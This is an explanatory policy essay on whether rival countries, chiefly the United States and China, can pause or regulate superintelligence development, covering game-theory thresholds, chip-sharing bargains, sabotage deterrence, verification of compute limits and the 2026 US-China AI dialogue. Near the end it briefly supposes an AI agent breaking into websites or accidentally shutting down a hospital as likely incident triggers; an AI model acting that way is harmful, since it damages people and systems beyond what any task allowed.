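| Two equally capable countries | A joint pause can last from | Pausing is best whatever the rival does from |
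| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner takes everything | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the benefit | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice the uncertainty | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |

Unequal countries have different incentives. Suppose the leader's advantage is twice as large as the boost from racing. The leader will then pause regardless of what the follower does, because it will probably win anyway. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will unless *C* is at least 3.9. An agreement between unequal countries therefore has to satisfy the follower above all.

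These results generously assume that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and still lets somebody build it. If a moratorium meant that nobody ever built it, and each country valued that outcome at 0, a joint pause would last only if *C* were at least 5.7. The results also depend on the risk from racing, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15% based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, the threshold for a lasting joint pause would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

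A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a *C* of 0, so it always races in an even contest. Katzke and Futerman draw a hopeful conclusion from the same fear of defeat because, they argue, holding back means nobody wins.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control over AI as harmful. They cite expert warnings, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that the public is concerned, but not that the people who would have to sign a moratorium are. Trump revoked the Biden order that Roussel and colleagues also cite as a sign of change. In November 2026 he called superintelligence "almost completely good", though he added that "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on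 human control of military SI*.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

One way to satisfy a follower is to offer it benefits in exchange for accepting limits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they could get help with nuclear power, and the nuclear states promised to work towards disarmament.

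Cullen O'Keefe adapted this bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and use chip controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Aschenbrenner imagines a similar offer from a coalition that is already winning. If other countries gave up their own projects, the coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to attack them.

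In Roussel's model, such a promise lowers the winner's advantage. If the distant follower in the earlier example could count on 30% of the benefit, it would join a pause once *C* reached 2.5 instead of 3.9. But the follower has to believe the winner will keep the promise after becoming much stronger.

The nuclear bargain has a mixed record. John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do, though alliances and American pressure probably deserve much of the credit. Civilian nuclear help can also contribute to weapons programmes. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *Spreading Temptation* (Matthew Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

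Chips are even easier to divert, because the same chip can run a hospital's software or train a dangerous model. A supplier could rent out computing power instead of selling chips, and cut off customers who broke the rules. That might suit a country with no frontier developers, but it is unlikely to satisfy China, which wants its own chip industry and has discouraged its companies from buying the H200 chip. The nuclear treaty is a poor model here too, because it mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons and left the superpowers to negotiate their own limits.

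### Threatening sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other through fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any country making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking a training run at first and eventually by bombing a data centre. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already in this position. They want governments to make the likely steps of escalation clear and put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

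Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reply in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that the nuclear comparison is misleading. A country can see incoming missiles and knows its own missiles would do terrible damage, but it may not notice a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory, and sabotage may only delay the project. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough or that a country would bomb a nuclear power's data centres.

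Suppose a country gains 10 from a successful project and loses 2 from a sabotaged one. The project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage is above 83%. A rival that is 90% likely to notice the project, and 90% likely to stop it after noticing, has only an 81% chance of stopping it, which is too low to deter the country. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which makes war more likely and the threat harder to believe.

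The threat also needs a clear trigger. If China warned that it would sabotage any "bid for dominance", American officials couldn't tell whether their next training run qualified, and Chinese officials might disagree among themselves. An agreement limiting training would provide a clear trigger. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a punishment for breaking an agreement than as a replacement for one, and even then the other side must be able to detect the violation.

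### Working together on protection

Rivals can cooperate without limiting AI if they choose work that gives neither side an advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall and co-authors, 2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. It finds two areas especially suitable: methods for verifying agreements, and shared protocols for developing and using AI safely.

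Biological protection needs similar sorting. *Biosecurity risks associated with vaccine platform technologies* (Jonas Sandbrink and Gregory Koblentz, 2022) does some of this. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to carry their instructions into the body. Researchers improving these vaccines may look for ways to help the carrier evade people's immunity, and someone could use the same methods to make a pathogen more dangerous. RNA vaccines don't need a carrier virus, so research on them is less risky.

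| Joint work | How safe it is to share | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods for verifying AI agreements | Fairly safe | They teach little about building better models, and both sides need to trust them |
| Protocols for testing models or reporting accidents | Fairly safe | Experts can agree on a procedure without showing each other a model |
| Detailed tests of dangerous abilities | Depends on the test | Questions and results may contain dangerous knowledge or reveal a country's strengths |
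| RNA vaccine platforms | Fairly safe | The work doesn't require improving a virus |
| Vaccines that use a carrier virus | Riskier | Methods for evading immunity could help an attacker |

Even the safest row needs some care, because if one country builds a monitoring device alone, the other will suspect a back door. Engineers from both countries should be able to take the device apart.

Sharing the cost makes such work more attractive to rivals. A country that counts half of its rival's gain as a loss wouldn't pay 6 alone for a published vaccine worth 10 to each side, because its net gain of 4 would be less than half of its rival's 10. If the two countries split the bill, each has a net gain of 7, or 3.5 after subtracting half of the other's. The Soviet Union and the United States divided the work against smallpox in a similar way.

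Joint protection has a better chance than the other two bargains because it requires little trust between the two sides. If one stops contributing, the other keeps what they have already made. The work doesn't slow anyone down, though, so it can reduce the harm from a race but not the incentive to race.

### What could inspectors see?

An agreement to limit AI development depends on each side having good evidence that the other is keeping it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the available methods by how much cooperation they require from the country being checked. Satellites, whistleblowers, customs records and electricity data require little or none. Inspectors need permission to enter a data centre or chip factory. Methods built into chips require rules about the hardware.

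| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | Usable now |
| How many advanced chips a country has | Factory and sales records, then physical counts | Possible now with access, but weak against smuggling |
| Which country a chip is in | Time it takes the chip to answer distant servers | Early products exist |
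| What the chips are doing | Monitors on cables, records kept by the chip, and repeats of sampled work | Mostly research |
| Whether a company is using AI to automate its research | Staff interviews, internal records and resident evaluators | Possible with deep access, but hard to make reliable |

Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much power. An Nvidia H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Smaller runs are easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which 10,000 H100s could do in about two months at typical efficiency. They would need about 14 megawatts, which is no more than many ordinary data centres use.

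Epoch AI has estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of language ability about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500. Katzke and Futerman admit that better methods, or training spread over many sites, would make compliance with a treaty harder to check.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they don't have to examine all of them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. A developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would check that the fingerprints matched it. If a country used 10% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 22 chips would have a 90% chance of including at least one that was used for it. If the country used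 1%, inspectors would need to sample about 230 for the same chance. These sample sizes are roughly the same for a country with 100,000 chips and one with 10 million.

Sampling can't catch chips that nobody has declared. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chips that report their location could help, and Nvidia built optional software for this in 2025. But older chips don't have it, and China has no reason to trust an American company's tracking software.

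A RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is optimistic about verification in the long run. It describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. If each layer independently had only a 40% chance of catching a violation, the six together would catch it 95% of the time. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these tools, and the layers may share weaknesses. For now, two governments could agree to count large data centres and have some confidence in the result, but they couldn't reliably check what the chips inside were doing.

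### Checking without giving away secrets

Governments may refuse even checks that work. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that they help an attacker. In the 1990s, for example, American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A government that expects such spying may prefer an expensive arms race to inspections.

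Katzke and Futerman summarise later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, according to which the conflict is worst when inspectors can't easily tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is used throughout the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that this rules out a treaty on AI in general. They think a treaty on superintelligence could work because a project to build superintelligence would need unusually large data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy.

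In 2024 it was easier to believe that states could check an agreement by monitoring data centres from outside. Frontier companies now use the same sites to serve customers, train new models and automate their own research. From outside, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks much like one used to design the next model. Inspectors would have to look inside, where they might also learn about trade secrets, military customers or security flaws. A country that fears sabotage has a further reason to keep them out, because an attacker could use a list of its most important data centres to choose targets.

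Inspectors have sometimes found ways to check compliance while learning little else. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles, which carried three warheads, but could keep the similar SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the missile's closed canister, which showed how many warheads were inside without revealing their design. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a data centre hadn't exceeded a training limit and reveal nothing else. Some of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to do this, so a government that wants the option of a treaty has reason to fund them before negotiations begin.

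### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China have started with promises that need little or no inspection. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and planned new bodies to discuss trade and investment. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the May meeting and a September one in Washington produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, but doesn't specify how much of it dates from May.

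US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. At the summit that followed, the countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November.

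According to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the US-China channel for AI incidents had no starting date, and the White House didn't specify which incidents would count or what information the countries would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then set a threshold for telling each other. He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan mentions an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

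States can partly check whether a rival is using a channel set up to warn of AI incidents. If an American AI agent damages a Chinese hospital, China will know whether it received a warning. But it probably won't find out about a near miss that stays inside an American laboratory, although a warning about that might be more useful. A channel also works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

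In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the US-China AI dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such testing methods are close to the shared protocols that Bucknall and co-authors consider suitable for rivals.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control.

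A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would be very hard to verify. An outsider can't see whether a commander chose a target or approved a machine's choice in two seconds, and a software update could remove the human altogether. The promise could still be useful if both sides already want humans in charge, since neither would then gain much by cheating.

The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He had recently promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so it is too early to read the announcement as support for a speed limit.

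Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced computing power, and China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

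Both governments confirmed that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). It is unclear whether the officials met that day. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, but an hour-long summit can't replace working out in detail what each country must report and who will answer when the other calls.
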